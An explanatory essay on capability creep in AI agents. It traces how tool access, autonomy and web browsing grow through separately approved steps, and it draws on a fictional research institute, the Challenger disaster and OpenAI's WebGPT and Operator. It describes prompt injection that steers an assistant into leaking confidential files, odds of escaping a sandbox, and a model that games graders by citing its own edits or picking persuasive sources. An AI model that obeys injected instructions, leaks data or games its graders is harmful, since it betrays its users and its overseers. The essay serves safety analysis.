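# Capability creep in AI research: how systems gain new access one justified step at a time

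## What it means to extend an AI system step by step

Capability creep is the gradual growth in what an AI system can perceive, access and do, through steps that people approve separately. The phrase is modeled on "mission creep" and "function creep", older terms for the drift of a military operation or a database beyond its original purpose.

These systems run on large language models, programs that developers train on huge amounts of text until they can continue almost any text. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, it could only read what a user typed and write an answer. In *GPT-6 Astra*, its developer, OpenAI, describes a later model as able to fill in online forms, organize a calendar, draft email and install software without help. Developers made most of this change in steps, usually with a sensible reason for each. It is harder to establish whether anyone judged the steps as a whole.

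### The model and the system around it

A language model on its own is a large file of numbers and a procedure for generating the next piece of text from the text before it. It has no internet connection and no memory of yesterday's conversation. The software around it, which engineers call a harness, provides everything else. The harness determines what the model receives and whether it arrives as text, images or sound, keeps or discards what the model wrote earlier, and carries out any actions.

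Different people may control the model and the system built around it. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, distinguishes the model developer, who trains the model; the system deployer, who builds the larger system and connects it to tools; and the user, who gives it a goal. In the paper's hypothetical example, a user asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the deployer could have required explicit approval for purchases, and the user could have withheld the credit card. The deployer makes most decisions about access, though one company is often both developer and deployer.

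Here, a capability is what a model can do given suitable inputs and tools. An affordance is something its surroundings let it do, such as send a web request or spend money. A model may write working code for deleting a database (a capability), but that code won't delete anything if the product never runs code (a missing affordance).

The effect of the setup around a model is easiest to see when the model itself stays the same. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small turn-based games. At each turn the system receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of legal moves. It isn't told the rules or the goal and has to work out both by playing. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard setup and 100% in one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to an announcement by the benchmark's organizer, ARC Prize, quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*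 (Mowshowitz, 2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon went from 49.8% to 97.5% in the same way.

The setups differ in what the model keeps between moves. In the standard setup, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that earlier work stays usable. For the earlier GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting, switching to the adapted setup raised the score from 62.7% to 98.6% and cut the cost by a third.

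GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, shows the mechanism more plainly. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* reported that the model's score on the benchmark's public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), in *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%*, the official harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again at each turn. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, raised the same model's score to 95.35% with a harness that has it write each game's rules as a program, check the program against past moves, and use it to plan. They reran weak games at higher effort and kept the better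 score, which helps the figure, but a second attempt by a system scoring 13% would not bring it close to 95%.

François Chollet, who devised the benchmark, considers general-purpose settings fair if every customer can use them. He says they raise "a potential parity issue" between providers, The Decoder reports, but he accepts this as long as everyone reports settings and cost. None of these changes gave a model access to anything beyond the game, yet one of them still raised a score by thirty points. This is less comfortable for safety, because a reviewer who has tested a model in one setup knows rather little about how it will behave in the next.

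### How text becomes action

A model produces text, so every action it takes passes through software that treats some of that text as a request. Take web search. The deployer places a description of the search tool in the model's input: its name, what it does, and the form a request must have. When the model writes a request in that form, say for "Vienna rents 1990 to 2000", the harness pauses the model, sends the query to a search engine and adds the results to the model's input. The model then continues with the results in view. That is a tool call. Once the machinery exists, another tool may take only a few lines of code, which is one reason extensions come so easily. (An extension, here, is one decision to add a modality or an affordance, or to loosen a limit on one.)

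An agent is a model that a harness runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the harness carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, until the model signals that the task is finished or reaches a limit on steps, time or money. Shavit and colleagues see no clear line between agents and other AI systems. They treat "agenticness" as a matter of degree along several dimensions, and say that adding browsing and code execution raises a language model's score on some of them. If they are right, a chatbot does not become an agent on any particular day, so there is no obvious point at which to stop and review it.

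Deployers have two common ways of limiting what an agent can do. One is a sandbox, an isolated computer environment meant to keep the agent's actions from reaching anything outside. If an agent deletes every file in a well-built sandbox, only copies are lost. However, any exception to the isolation weakens it, including a network connection for downloading software. The other is a permission prompt, which asks a person to approve an action, such as sending a message, before the agent takes it. How well the prompt protects depends on how carefully the person reads it.

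These limits matter because of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI system reads in order to redirect what the system does. A language model receives its user's request and the web page it has opened as a single text, and it does not reliably distinguish between them. A page might contain, in white letters on a white background, an instruction to ignore the question and send the user's files to some address. The harm depends on the system's affordances. An assistant that can only reply to its user produces a strange summary, whereas one with access to email may send the files.

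### A research assistant in seven steps

Suppose a small institute for housing research sets up an AI assistant for its staff. The first version answers questions about text that people paste in. The institute's security officer reviews it thoroughly and approves it on the condition that a staff member reads whatever it writes before it leaves the institute. Over the next eighteen months, the team in charge makes seven additions.

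| Step | Addition | The team's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Web search, which returns titles and short extracts | The assistant invents references, and staff already check them with a search engine |
| 2 | Following links to full pages | It already sees extracts from these pages, and extracts mislead |
| 3 | Reading files in the shared folder | Staff already paste in passages from the same files |
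| 4 | Running code in a sandbox | It already writes code, which staff run on their own laptops; a sandbox is safer |
| 5 | Sending email, with a permission prompt for each message | It already drafts the messages, and a person still approves each one |
| 6 | Filling in web forms, with the same prompt | It already writes to data archives by email, and some archives accept only forms |
| 7 | Running overnight, without prompts | It already does all of this by day; staff approve nearly every prompt, and jobs stall when nobody is there to click |

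These are good reasons. The fourth may even describe a net gain in safety, since running a language model's code in a sandbox is safer than running it on a researcher's laptop. All of them use the word "already", and each is a local justification, meaning a reason that compares an extension only with the state of the system just before it. For example, the team compares sending email with drafting it and finds little difference.

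A baseline is the earlier state against which someone compares a proposed change. At step 5, the team's baseline is the assistant as it was after step 4. The security officer, if asked, might have used the text-only version, the last one to receive a full review. The cumulative change is the difference between that version and the current one. By step 7, a program that answered questions about pasted text has become one that reads private files, visits any website and sends things out at night with nobody watching.

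The choice of baseline decides which dangers come into view. Imagine that someone publishes a page of rent statistics with a prompt injection in it. At two in the morning the assistant follows a link to the page, reads the hidden instructions, opens a folder of confidential interviews with tenants, and pastes them into a form on the same site. This takes link-following, file access, form-filling and the absence of a person, four affordances from four separate requests. None of the requests describes it. The form-filling request compares forms with email, and on that comparison there is little to worry about. (Small risks also accumulate where the steps do not combine at all.)

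Step 7 adds no tools but gives the system more autonomy. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) distinguish an agent's agency, its capacity to form and carry out an intention, from its autonomy, the extent to which it is designed to operate without user involvement. Tools increase agency. A program that can only call a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has little agency and much autonomy, while a well-equipped agent that keeps asking its user for feedback has much agency and little autonomy. They define five levels of autonomy, from lowest to highest, by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Their running example changes only that role and keeps the model, tools and computer the same. An operator plans the work while the agent suggests search terms; a consultant comments and asks for changes while the agent plans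 and carries out the work. By this account, autonomy is a design decision, not an automatic result of having a good model. The institute's team could truthfully write "no new tools" on its seventh request while moving the staff from approvers to something close to observers.

### What counts as creep

The team could have made the same seven additions without any creep. It could have begun with a plan that described the final assistant, including its access to files and email and its unattended overnight runs, and asked the security officer to approve that assistant as a whole. Once the officer agreed, the team could have added one tool a month and fixed faults along the way. Staged release like this is often more careful than releasing everything at once, because each stage yields evidence before the next begins. Creep depends on how the additions were approved, so small steps and a powerful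 result are not enough to establish it.

An openly stated ambition is weaker than a plan, though, because a company can announce that it is building agents without having judged any particular combination of access. A review of the announced goal would have revealed little about combining access to rent statistics and tenant interviews.

Creep also differs from improvement in the model itself. On ARC Prize's own setup, the best score for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 was 7.8%, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% that September. The model changed while its affordances stayed broadly the same, the opposite of the comparison between setups. In practice the two kinds of growth mix. Shavit and colleagues observe that gains in performance can "unlock" a system's ability to act as an agent. If an institute allows code execution when its model can barely finish a short script, the same permission may let the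 system do much more after two model upgrades. Upgrading the model is not itself an extension, but it can invalidate the earlier approval.

Two findings would count as evidence of creep. The first is that nobody with authority ever judged the combined effect of the steps. In that case, the record contains approvals for single steps, each compared with the one before, but no assessment of the whole system against the last fully reviewed version. This is hard to establish from outside because companies do not publish every internal review. The second finding is that a condition set at an early step was later dropped without discussion. Concrete evidence for this can consist of the text of the condition, a date by which the system no longer met it, and a search that finds no explanation in between. If the developer gave its reasons for dropping the condition, the change may have been unwise,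 but it is not creep.

The fictional institute fails on both counts. The security officer saw only the first version. For email, a permission prompt enforced the rule that a person reads everything the assistant writes before it leaves the building, until the seventh request removed the prompt to keep jobs from stalling overnight. Strictly speaking, the rule had lapsed at the first step, because the assistant also writes search queries and nobody read those before they went out.

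## How acceptable steps can add up to an unacceptable total

The staff of the housing institute gave a fair reason for each of their seven requests and ended up with a system that could leak tenants' interviews at two in the morning. This can happen even if nobody reasons badly. Five mechanisms can cause it, and distinguishing them is useful because a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

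### Addition

Suppose a team makes twelve extensions to a system, and each independently adds a 0.5% chance per year of serious harm. A reviewer who assesses each one separately and tolerates a yearly risk of up to 1% will approve all twelve. The chance of a year without serious harm is then 0.995^12, or about 94.2%, so the combined yearly risk is about 5.8%. Over five years, the risk is about 26%.

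The assumption of independence matters less than it might seem. If no two of the harms ever occurred in the same year, the total would be the sum of the twelve risks, 6%, which is the highest it can be. If one hidden flaw caused all of them, so that they always occurred together, the total would be 0.5%. Most real systems fall between these two extremes.

The reviewer has no running total of the risk. Suppose the institute would refuse any system with a yearly risk above 2%. Four of these extensions bring the system's yearly risk to just under that limit, and the fifth takes it over, even though the fifth request looks exactly like the first.

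### Combination

A running total of risk is accurate only if each extension adds a separate risk. Many harms need two or three affordances at once, so the total can be far too low. Twelve affordances form 66 pairs and 220 triples. The second affordance adds one pair, while the twelfth adds 11 pairs and 55 triples. A team that tests the twelfth affordance only on its own has examined one of 67 new possible sources of harm.

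Most combinations, such as a calculator and a calendar, are harmless. The best-known dangerous one gives a single system access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way of communicating with the outside. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", warned against it in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). Together, the three make possible the kind of theft that threatened the tenants' interviews, and the theft fails if any one of them is missing.

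The outward channel is easy to overlook. Willison points out that any tool that can make a web request can send out stolen text, even if it only loads an image, because the request itself can contain the text. The housing institute was therefore exposed long before anyone let the assistant fill in forms. From step 2, the assistant could open pages written by strangers and send text out in the address of the next page it opened. The team's reason for adding the shared folder in step 3 was true, but adding it completed the dangerous combination.

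Suppose four of the twelve affordances give access to private data, four others bring in untrusted content and the remaining four can communicate externally. Then 64 of the 220 triples are lethal trifectas, and testing each affordance separately would find none of them. A reviewer can label each affordance with the properties it has and check whether the new one completes the set, without running 220 tests. Some affordances need several labels. An email inbox, for example, holds private data and lets any stranger write to the model. Willison describes a connector for the code-hosting site GitHub that had all three properties, since it could read public comments, open private code and publish changes.

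Filters for detecting malicious instructions help less than their advertised success rates suggest. If a filter stops 95% of attacks, an attacker tries twenty differently worded pages, and the results are independent, at least one page gets through 64% of the time. Willison therefore advises users to avoid the combination. His rule is easy to apply, but it covers only one kind of harm. An agent with no access to secrets can still delete a database, and nobody has a complete list of dangerous combinations.

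### A moving baseline

A team might let an agent run unattended for 60 minutes, under a policy that allows any increase of up to 10% without a new review. After twelve increases of 10%, the limit would be 188 minutes, and after twenty-four it would be nearly ten hours, though the team had followed its policy throughout. If the policy instead measured the 10% from the last reviewed limit, the team could not go above 66 minutes without a new review.

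The two versions of the rule are worded almost identically, and people seldom notice which one they are using. A baseline shifts most easily when nobody writes it down. An employee who joined the institute after step 4 has never worked with the text-only assistant, so she sees the version with web search and a sandbox as normal.

### An expired premise

An approval can also stop being justified while the system's access stays the same. Suppose that escaping from a certain sandbox takes five successive exploits. A model with a 50% chance of succeeding at each one escapes in about 3% of attempts. An upgraded model with a 90% chance at each escapes in about 59%. Nobody has changed the sandbox or requested more access, but the approval assumed that the model wasn't good enough to get out, and the upgrade made that assumption false.

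Anthropic argued, in the case of computer use, that it is better to introduce a risky affordance while models are still weak. That argument may be right when someone makes it, but because it depends on the models being weak, it does not justify keeping the affordance for a later model. Later models can arrive quickly. The leap on ARC-AGI-3 from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra took only about two months. Premises about people can also stop being true, since someone who carefully reads five permission prompts a day may not do the same with fifty.

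### Divided decisions

In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, traced the disaster to separate decisions about ship and harbor design, cargo and passenger handling, scheduling, and vessel operation. Added equipment, overloaded trucks and excess passengers had made the ship less stable. Managers had transferred it to Zeebrugge, where the berth required a different docking procedure, and the crew worked under time pressure. People in each department were trying to save money on their own part of the work. Each department's safety margin depended on what the others were doing, which it couldn't see.

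With AI systems, the steps are often divided between companies. A developer replaces the model, a deployer adds a tool, and a user connects a mailbox. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to AI systems, lets users combine tools from many vendors, but each vendor can review only what it sells. Willison notes that someone can assemble the lethal trifecta this way from products that are each sound on their own, and that no vendor can then fix it.

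### A rational route to a bad result

Philosophers have studied a purer version of the problem, in which one person makes all the decisions with full knowledge. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990), Warren Quinn imagined a man wearing a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its settings run from 0 to 1,000, and he cannot feel the difference between neighboring ones. Once a week he may advance the dial by one setting and receive $10,000, but he may never turn it back.

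Each week it seems sensible to advance, since he will feel no worse and have more money. At setting 1,000 he has $10 million and is in so much pain that he would give it all back to be rid of the device. His preferences are circular, because he prefers each setting to the one before it but prefers 0 to 1,000. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, gives the example of someone outside a doughnut shop who can reason the same way, since one more doughnut never makes a noticeable difference to anyone's weight.

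Defenders of standard decision theory deny that a rational person could value every step in this way. They say some steps must matter, whether or not the person can feel them. White objects that this denies the puzzle instead of solving it. But for many risks from AI systems, the standard reply seems to me correct enough to act on, because a risk of half a percent is real even if nobody notices it, and someone can add such risks up. The puzzle remains where there is no agreed unit, as in deciding how much autonomy is too much.

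Quinn answered that the man should choose a reasonable stopping point at the outset and keep to it. White replies that a man who never made a plan would clearly go wrong by advancing all the way to 1,000, yet he wouldn't have broken any plan. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman place the mistake in the whole series of choices. They argue that a fairly pain-free life is a vague goal, like writing a good book. No particular afternoon of typing is necessary for the book, but a writer who skips every afternoon will not finish it. Each turn of the dial may therefore be rational even though the series is not, and a rational person must sometimes decline what looks best this week. Portmore, in *What’s a rational self-torturer to do?*, also accepts that advancing may always satisfy the man's preferences better, but denies that he always ought to advance.

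White proposes to judge the man's choices by the plans it would have been reasonable to adopt at the start, whether or not he adopted one. This test also works well for organizations. A company that never decided how much access its agent should have can't defend itself by saying it broke no plan, because a reviewer can still ask where a sensible committee would have stopped.

Quinn's story shows a limit on what such a reviewer can achieve. At the start of each week, the man can try any setting, including 0, before the dial returns to its place. He knows the cumulative change, but he still has to choose between 500 and 501. Similarly, comparing a system with its original version shows how much it has changed, but not which step to refuse. Someone has to set a stopping point in advance, and its exact place will be somewhat arbitrary. The operator of an AI system has a great advantage over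 the self-torturer because the operator can still switch off most affordances.

### Steps that make the next step easier

Turning the dial to 500 doesn't make the step to 501 more attractive than the step to 500 was. In organizations, though, one step often does change the next decision. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), by the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, examines how this happens. It counts as a slippery slope any case where a decision you may like materially raises the chance that other people will later make one you oppose. What matters is whether those people are likely to draw a line between the two decisions, not whether a clear line exists.

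His main example is the fear that gun registration will lead to confiscation. He lists six possible routes and finds only two fairly plausible: a register makes confiscation easier because the government knows which houses to search, and it may supply the legal grounds for searching them. Earlier steps can make later ones easier in software too. Suppose a team thinks a tool for filling in web forms is worth five weeks of work. Building it from scratch would take eight weeks, so the team declines. Once the email tool exists, with its permission prompts and logs, the form tool would take only two weeks. The team now builds it, even though they value it no more than before.

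Limited attention and people's attitudes can also help small steps add up. People with little time ignore small proposals or defer to whoever seems to know, and anyone who fights a small change risks looking petty. Journalists lose interest by the sixth or seventh step. An existing practice also tends to look acceptable, and people feel that similar cases deserve similar treatment. The institute appealed to that feeling in its sixth request, when it pointed out that some archives accept only forms. Volokh wrote about voters, legislators and judges, and says only that much of the analysis may also fit administrative decisions. Applying it to a product team is an inference, though people outside legislatures are short of time too.

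Volokh argues that people who can stop now may no longer be willing to stop later, even if they remain able to, as a common reply holds. He concedes that it is usually very hard to tell whether the first decision caused the later one or the later one would have come anyway. The same doubt applies to AI, because customers wanted systems that could act for them, and developers might have built such systems whatever they had released first.

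Fear of a bad later decision can block a good one now, a problem Volokh calls the "slippery slope inefficiency." A security officer who refused the sandbox because it might lead to email access would have left staff running the model's code on their own laptops. Enoch (2001), in *Once You Start Using Slippery Slope Arguments*, argues that slippery slope arguments depend on people being poor at sticking to distinctions. If people are, they will also be poor at telling good slippery slope arguments from bad ones, and had better not use any. Fumagalli (2018), in *Slipping on Slippery Slope Arguments*, rejects calls to abandon these arguments, pointing to mechanisms that do produce slippery slopes in real life.

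Enoch's objection is somewhat persuasive against refusing a harmless step because of what might follow it. It is much weaker against checking the total after several steps, because that check doesn't require predicting what anyone will do next.

### How organizations drift

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in the joints of a booster rocket. Engineers had found damage to these seals for years, and the day before the launch some of them objected to flying in the cold. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster described production pressure and broken rules, and the public concluded that managers had knowingly gambled.

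The sociologist Diane Vaughan began with the same suspicion. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) describes how she studied the three most controversial apparent rule violations and found that all of them complied with NASA's rules. She dropped her hypothesis and reconstructed the decisions about the boosters from 1977 to 1985, using an archive of more than 122,000 pages. She attributed those decisions to "mistake, not misconduct". She called the process the normalization of deviance, in which people come to treat a departure from a safety norm as normal because nothing has yet gone wrong.

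Vaughan's *System Effects* describes how engineers came to accept damage to the shuttle because they misread the evidence. Some signals were mixed. A flight with damage was often followed by one with less or none, so engineers believed they had fixed the problem. Other signals were weak because the circumstances seemed unlikely to recur. Eventually damage became so frequent that engineers took it as a sign that the shuttle was behaving as predicted. Each decision to accept some damage shifted the standard for the next one, although nobody had decided to change the standard.

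NASA's Flight Readiness Review had four tiers and was formal, adversarial and open to all. But the upper tiers depended on the project engineers for their information, so each tier passed on the conclusion of the one below. Vaughan calls this "structural secrecy", meaning that the organization's structure hid the seriousness of a problem that everyone knew about. NASA always stopped flights for clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct, but ambiguous problems, which the shuttle seemed to tolerate, got through.

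Twenty-four shuttle flights had returned safely before *Challenger*'s last, but that record was far too short to show that the shuttle was as safe as people believed. A vehicle with a 12% chance of failure on every flight would still complete 24 in a row about one time in twenty. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, after insulating foam struck it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) notes that foam may have come loose on every mission. The program manager said "We were comfortable with it" when first commenting on foam, a few days after the accident.

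Rasmussen explains what pushes people towards the kind of danger that Vaughan describes them coming to accept. He pictures work as moving within a space bounded by bankruptcy, unbearable workload and unsafe performance. Managers push work away from bankruptcy, workers push it away from overload, and everyone constantly tries small variations, so work tends to migrate towards the safety boundary. Safety campaigns counter this movement only while they continue.

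Extra layers of protection can hide this movement. If three independent barriers each fail once in a hundred times, all three fail together once in a million. If two of them stop working because staff no longer maintain them, the chance of all three failing rises ten-thousandfold, but an ordinary day looks the same. Rasmussen concludes that such defenses tend to degrade over time under cost pressure, and he recommends making the boundary of safe operation visible to the people who work near it. A later simulation, *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem*, reproduces the drift he described. This shows that his account is internally consistent, but not that real organizations behave this way.

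Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues summarize Sidney Dekker's book *Drift into Failure* as arguing that organizations under lasting competitive pressure move gradually towards the edge of safe operation, and that each small adaptation makes the next easier to justify. This is similar to the slope Volokh describes, but it happens in an engineering department rather than a legislature.

### Are AI laboratories drifting?

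*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) applies four mechanisms from this body of work to the companies that build the most advanced models. Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle, until those who urge caution have to prove their case. False assurance comes from treating the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. Structural secrecy keeps warnings from the people who could act on them. Independent oversight weakens as regulators come to rely on the companies they supervise.

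They find all four in AI. Companies race one another, and the United States races China. Each generation of models that people use without a catastrophe makes it harder to demand stricter standards for the next. Safety researchers and product managers work in separate teams under different incentives, and several researchers have publicly quit, complaining that products came first. The companies also write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies, which the paper compares to Boeing's role in certifying the 737 MAX.

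These four mechanisms help explain why an organization fails to notice a growing total. False assurance shifts the baseline, and structural secrecy keeps separate decisions from being considered together. But Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence, mostly other people's observations, is weak and includes no "smoking gun". A company that keeps revising its safety policy may be normalizing danger, or it may be learning. They suggest checking whether revisions follow new safety findings, which would suggest learning, or moves by competitors, which would suggest normalization, but they have not yet done so. They also grant that AI companies talk about these risks far more openly than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage.

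The choice of cases is also a problem. Barkett and colleagues draw their pattern from *Challenger*, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, and the 737 MAX crashes. They chose these cases for their thorough records, which investigators compiled because the cases ended in disaster. Even if nine in ten organizations that suffered a disaster had drifted beforehand, that would not show how dangerous drift is, because nine in ten organizations without a disaster might have drifted too. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their cases cannot establish how often these processes end in failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found normalization in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. If normalization is as common as this suggests, most of it presumably does not end in catastrophe.

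### The case for small steps

Many writers on decision-making consider small steps the safest way to proceed. The political scientist Charles Lindblom gave the classic defense in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959). He argued that an official who tries to list every goal, option and consequence before acting will fail, because nobody has the knowledge or the time. People can't rank their values in the abstract, and they discover what they want by choosing between concrete alternatives. An official who compares a few options that differ slightly from present policy needs to understand only the differences, can draw on experience with earlier steps, and can correct a mistake before it grows.

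On this view, a local justification is a strength. The housing institute knows a great deal about its present assistant and very little about an imaginary one with twelve new affordances, so a comparison with the present one rests on better information. Lindblom even defended dividing decisions among many agencies that each protect some interest. One agency will often catch a harm that another overlooked, and together they may catch harms better than a central planner could. He admitted that the method can miss good policies that do not lie on the path of successive steps.

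OpenAI made a similar case for releasing AI gradually in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), arguing that this gives the public, companies and governments time to understand what is coming and adapt, and that developers learn things from real use that they could not have predicted in a laboratory. The alternative to many small releases may be one large release after years of private development, with no experience to guide anyone. OpenAI added that the balance between the benefits and risks of deployment could shift as systems grow more powerful, and that it would then change its approach.

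Prompt injection provides some evidence for this view. Willison lists 17 products in which people had demonstrated data theft by June 2025, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023. Vendors promptly fixed almost all of these cases, usually by closing the channel that let data out. Researchers found the weakness while assistants could do comparatively little, which is surely better than finding it in an agent that runs a company's accounts. But the list also supports the opposing view, because one company after another shipped the same kind of flaw for more than two years. The industry therefore learned less from each repair than the theory of learning from deployment would predict.

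Small steps are safer than large ones when people can see the harm from each step before they take the next, and can undo the step that caused it. Both conditions are harder to meet than they seem.

Rare harms are hard for a single institute to detect. An institute with a yearly risk of 0.5% would wait 200 years, on average, for its first case. A thousand similar institutes would together see about five cases a year, provided they reported them. Wide release therefore makes rare harms easier to detect, partly because it causes more of them. Theft is even harder to detect, because a skilled thief gives the user a normal-looking answer.

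Whether a team learns about a fault in time depends on how fast it makes changes as well as how fast faults are reported. If a new affordance introduces a fault that takes six months to come to light, and the team adds one affordance a month, six more will be in place by then, and it may be difficult to tell which one caused the fault. If the team also adopts a new model in the meantime, its earlier experience becomes less informative.

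An engineer can usually remove a tool in minutes, but nobody can recall interviews that have already been sent outside. Removal also becomes harder once people have arranged their work around the tool. The staff can still go back, but, as Volokh warned, they are no longer willing to.

Even good feedback may not be enough. NASA's engineers could inspect the seals between flights and had time to stop, but each inspection helped shift the standard they were using. This is why Barkett and colleagues distinguish between staged releases that go ahead unless there is evidence of danger and those that go ahead only when there is evidence of safety. In the second kind, the people who can halt the release also do not answer to the people who want to ship. On the night before the *Challenger* launch, those who wanted to wait had to make the case for delay, and Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger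 Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that they did not have enough data to persuade the managers.

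## Documents on web access: from search queries to browsers that act

In December 2021, researchers at OpenAI who had connected a language model to a search engine judged the risk very low, but they proposed that developers should have to make a stronger case for such access as models improve. The burden of proof would fall on those who wanted to go ahead, roughly the opposite of what the *Challenger* engineers had faced. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic have since widened web access several times and published something about each step. Readers can use these documents to follow both the rule and the limits that came with it.

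### A browser made of text

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues trained versions of GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, to answer questions using the web. At each step, the model received a text-only summary containing the question, the text at its current place on a page, the passages it had collected and the number of actions it had left. It replied with one of a few commands: search with Microsoft's Bing, follow a link, scroll, find a phrase, go back, copy a passage as a reference, or stop. The software ignored anything else the model wrote. After at most 100 actions, the model composed an answer from the passages it had copied.

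Nakano and colleagues wanted references because they made the answers easier to grade. Deciding whether a claim is true can take expertise and a lot of research. It is much easier to judge whether a quoted passage supports the claim, and graders agree on that more often. People chose the better answer in each of about 21,500 pairs, and the team used most of these choices to train the system. In the final tests, people preferred the best model's answers to those of human demonstrators 56% of the time. The team also reported early signs of a weakness in the method, which is that a model rewarded for convincing graders may choose persuasive references over fair ones.

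The WebGPT paper's three-paragraph section on live web access gives the example of a model that can fill in forms. Such a model might edit Wikipedia and then cite its own edit as a reliable-looking source. Even if no human demonstrated this behavior, reinforcement learning, a training method that strengthens whatever behavior scores well, would probably reinforce it if the model ever stumbled on it.

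They considered the actual risk "very low" for two reasons. The model could only send queries to Bing and follow links that already existed, so it had no direct way to edit anything. It was also far too weak to find a way around that restriction. In its announcement of the project, OpenAI was a little more cautious about the first reason, noting that even following links "can have side-effects". (On some badly built websites, opening an address is enough to delete something.)

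Both reasons could stop holding, so Nakano and colleagues wrote that the burden of proof for giving models access to the web should rise with their capabilities, "even at train time". They suggested tripwire tests, which are traps designed to catch a model exploiting its surroundings. OpenAI added that it was working on internal safeguards. Nakano and colleagues did not specify what level of capability would require more proof, what kind of proof would count, or who would judge whether a developer had supplied it.

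### The objection on LessWrong

On LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, critics objected to where this work was heading. One granted that GPT-3 with a browser posed little danger, but worried that the project trained a model to act skillfully in a setting where some actions can't be undone and people can't supervise every action, and that other developers would copy the method. Another thought that developers should, at a minimum, keep an AI off the internet.

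Jacob Hilton, who helped lead the WebGPT project, responded to the worry about letting AI "out of the box" in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* (2022). He took the worry seriously but thought the case for it was weak. He argued that more capable models need less access to cause harm, so restrictions would have to be severe to make much difference, and severe restrictions would greatly hinder research. He favored evaluating the risks carefully beforehand, with monitoring, and saw an advantage in finding problems while the stakes were low. He drew one "bright line" at training models on tasks that actually require side effects in the real world, and wrote that developers should think carefully before crossing it.

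Other defenders made the related argument that a weak model with good tools can do the same work as a strong model without them, and is less dangerous. They also pointed out that WebGPT learned from people's ratings of its answers and browsing, and received no reward for its long-term effects on the world.

The critics had a fair reply to Hilton, which was that if a capable model needs very little access to do harm, its access should be severely restricted, and that the burden on research does not make the danger smaller. The defenders' argument about weak models is stronger, but it applies to a model that pursues harmful ends of its own. In prompt injection the harm comes from an outsider, and a weak model may be easier to fool than a strong one. Nakano and colleagues had worried that a capable model might escape its restrictions, but the main worry in the later documents is that a model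 could be tricked into misusing the access it has.

### Read-only browsing for ChatGPT

In March 2023, ChatGPT users began to get web browsing, which had been a research prototype. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) introduced a browsing tool, at first for a small group from a waiting list, and cited WebGPT as one of its motivations. Models knew only what was in their training data, which went out of date, and users had been asking for more. OpenAI also repeated the argument for references, this time because users could check an answer against its sources.

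OpenAI kept the ban on forms and stated it as a technical limit, allowing ChatGPT's browser to send only GET requests. Browsers normally use these to fetch pages, while submitting a form usually requires a POST request. OpenAI wrote that the limit reduced some risks without eliminating them, and that it had left out "transactional" operations because they created more openings for security and safety problems. GET requests can still leak data, so the limit did more to protect websites from ChatGPT's actions than to protect users from data theft.

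One of the two reasons from 2021 was still broadly true, since ChatGPT's browser could not edit Wikipedia. The other was becoming outdated, because ChatGPT now ran on better models than GPT-3. OpenAI offered more evidence than before. Its staff and outside testers had attacked the plugin system and found that, without safeguards, plugins could carry out prompt injections, send fraudulent email and misuse the information they received. But the ban covered only OpenAI's own browser, and the same announcement introduced plugins from companies such as Instacart and Expedia that could act for a user without going through that browser.

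According to *ChatGPT plugs into the internet's real-time data firehose* (Lazzaro, 2023), OpenAI released a browsing feature in June 2023 and quickly pulled it because it was bypassing paywalls and privacy settings. The feature, called Browse with Bing, returned to paying customers at the end of September. OpenAI announced the return on LinkedIn and X, without a blog post. Small-step development worked here much as its defenders describe, since the fault came to light early and the developer could undo the step. The fault was also easy to see, because anyone could compare ChatGPT's answer with an article behind a paywall.

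### Forms, clicks and confirmations

The ban on submitting forms ended with Operator, which OpenAI released as a research preview in January 2025. Operator viewed web pages in its own browser and typed, clicked and scrolled as a person would. It needed to submit forms because it was designed to carry out tasks such as placing an order.

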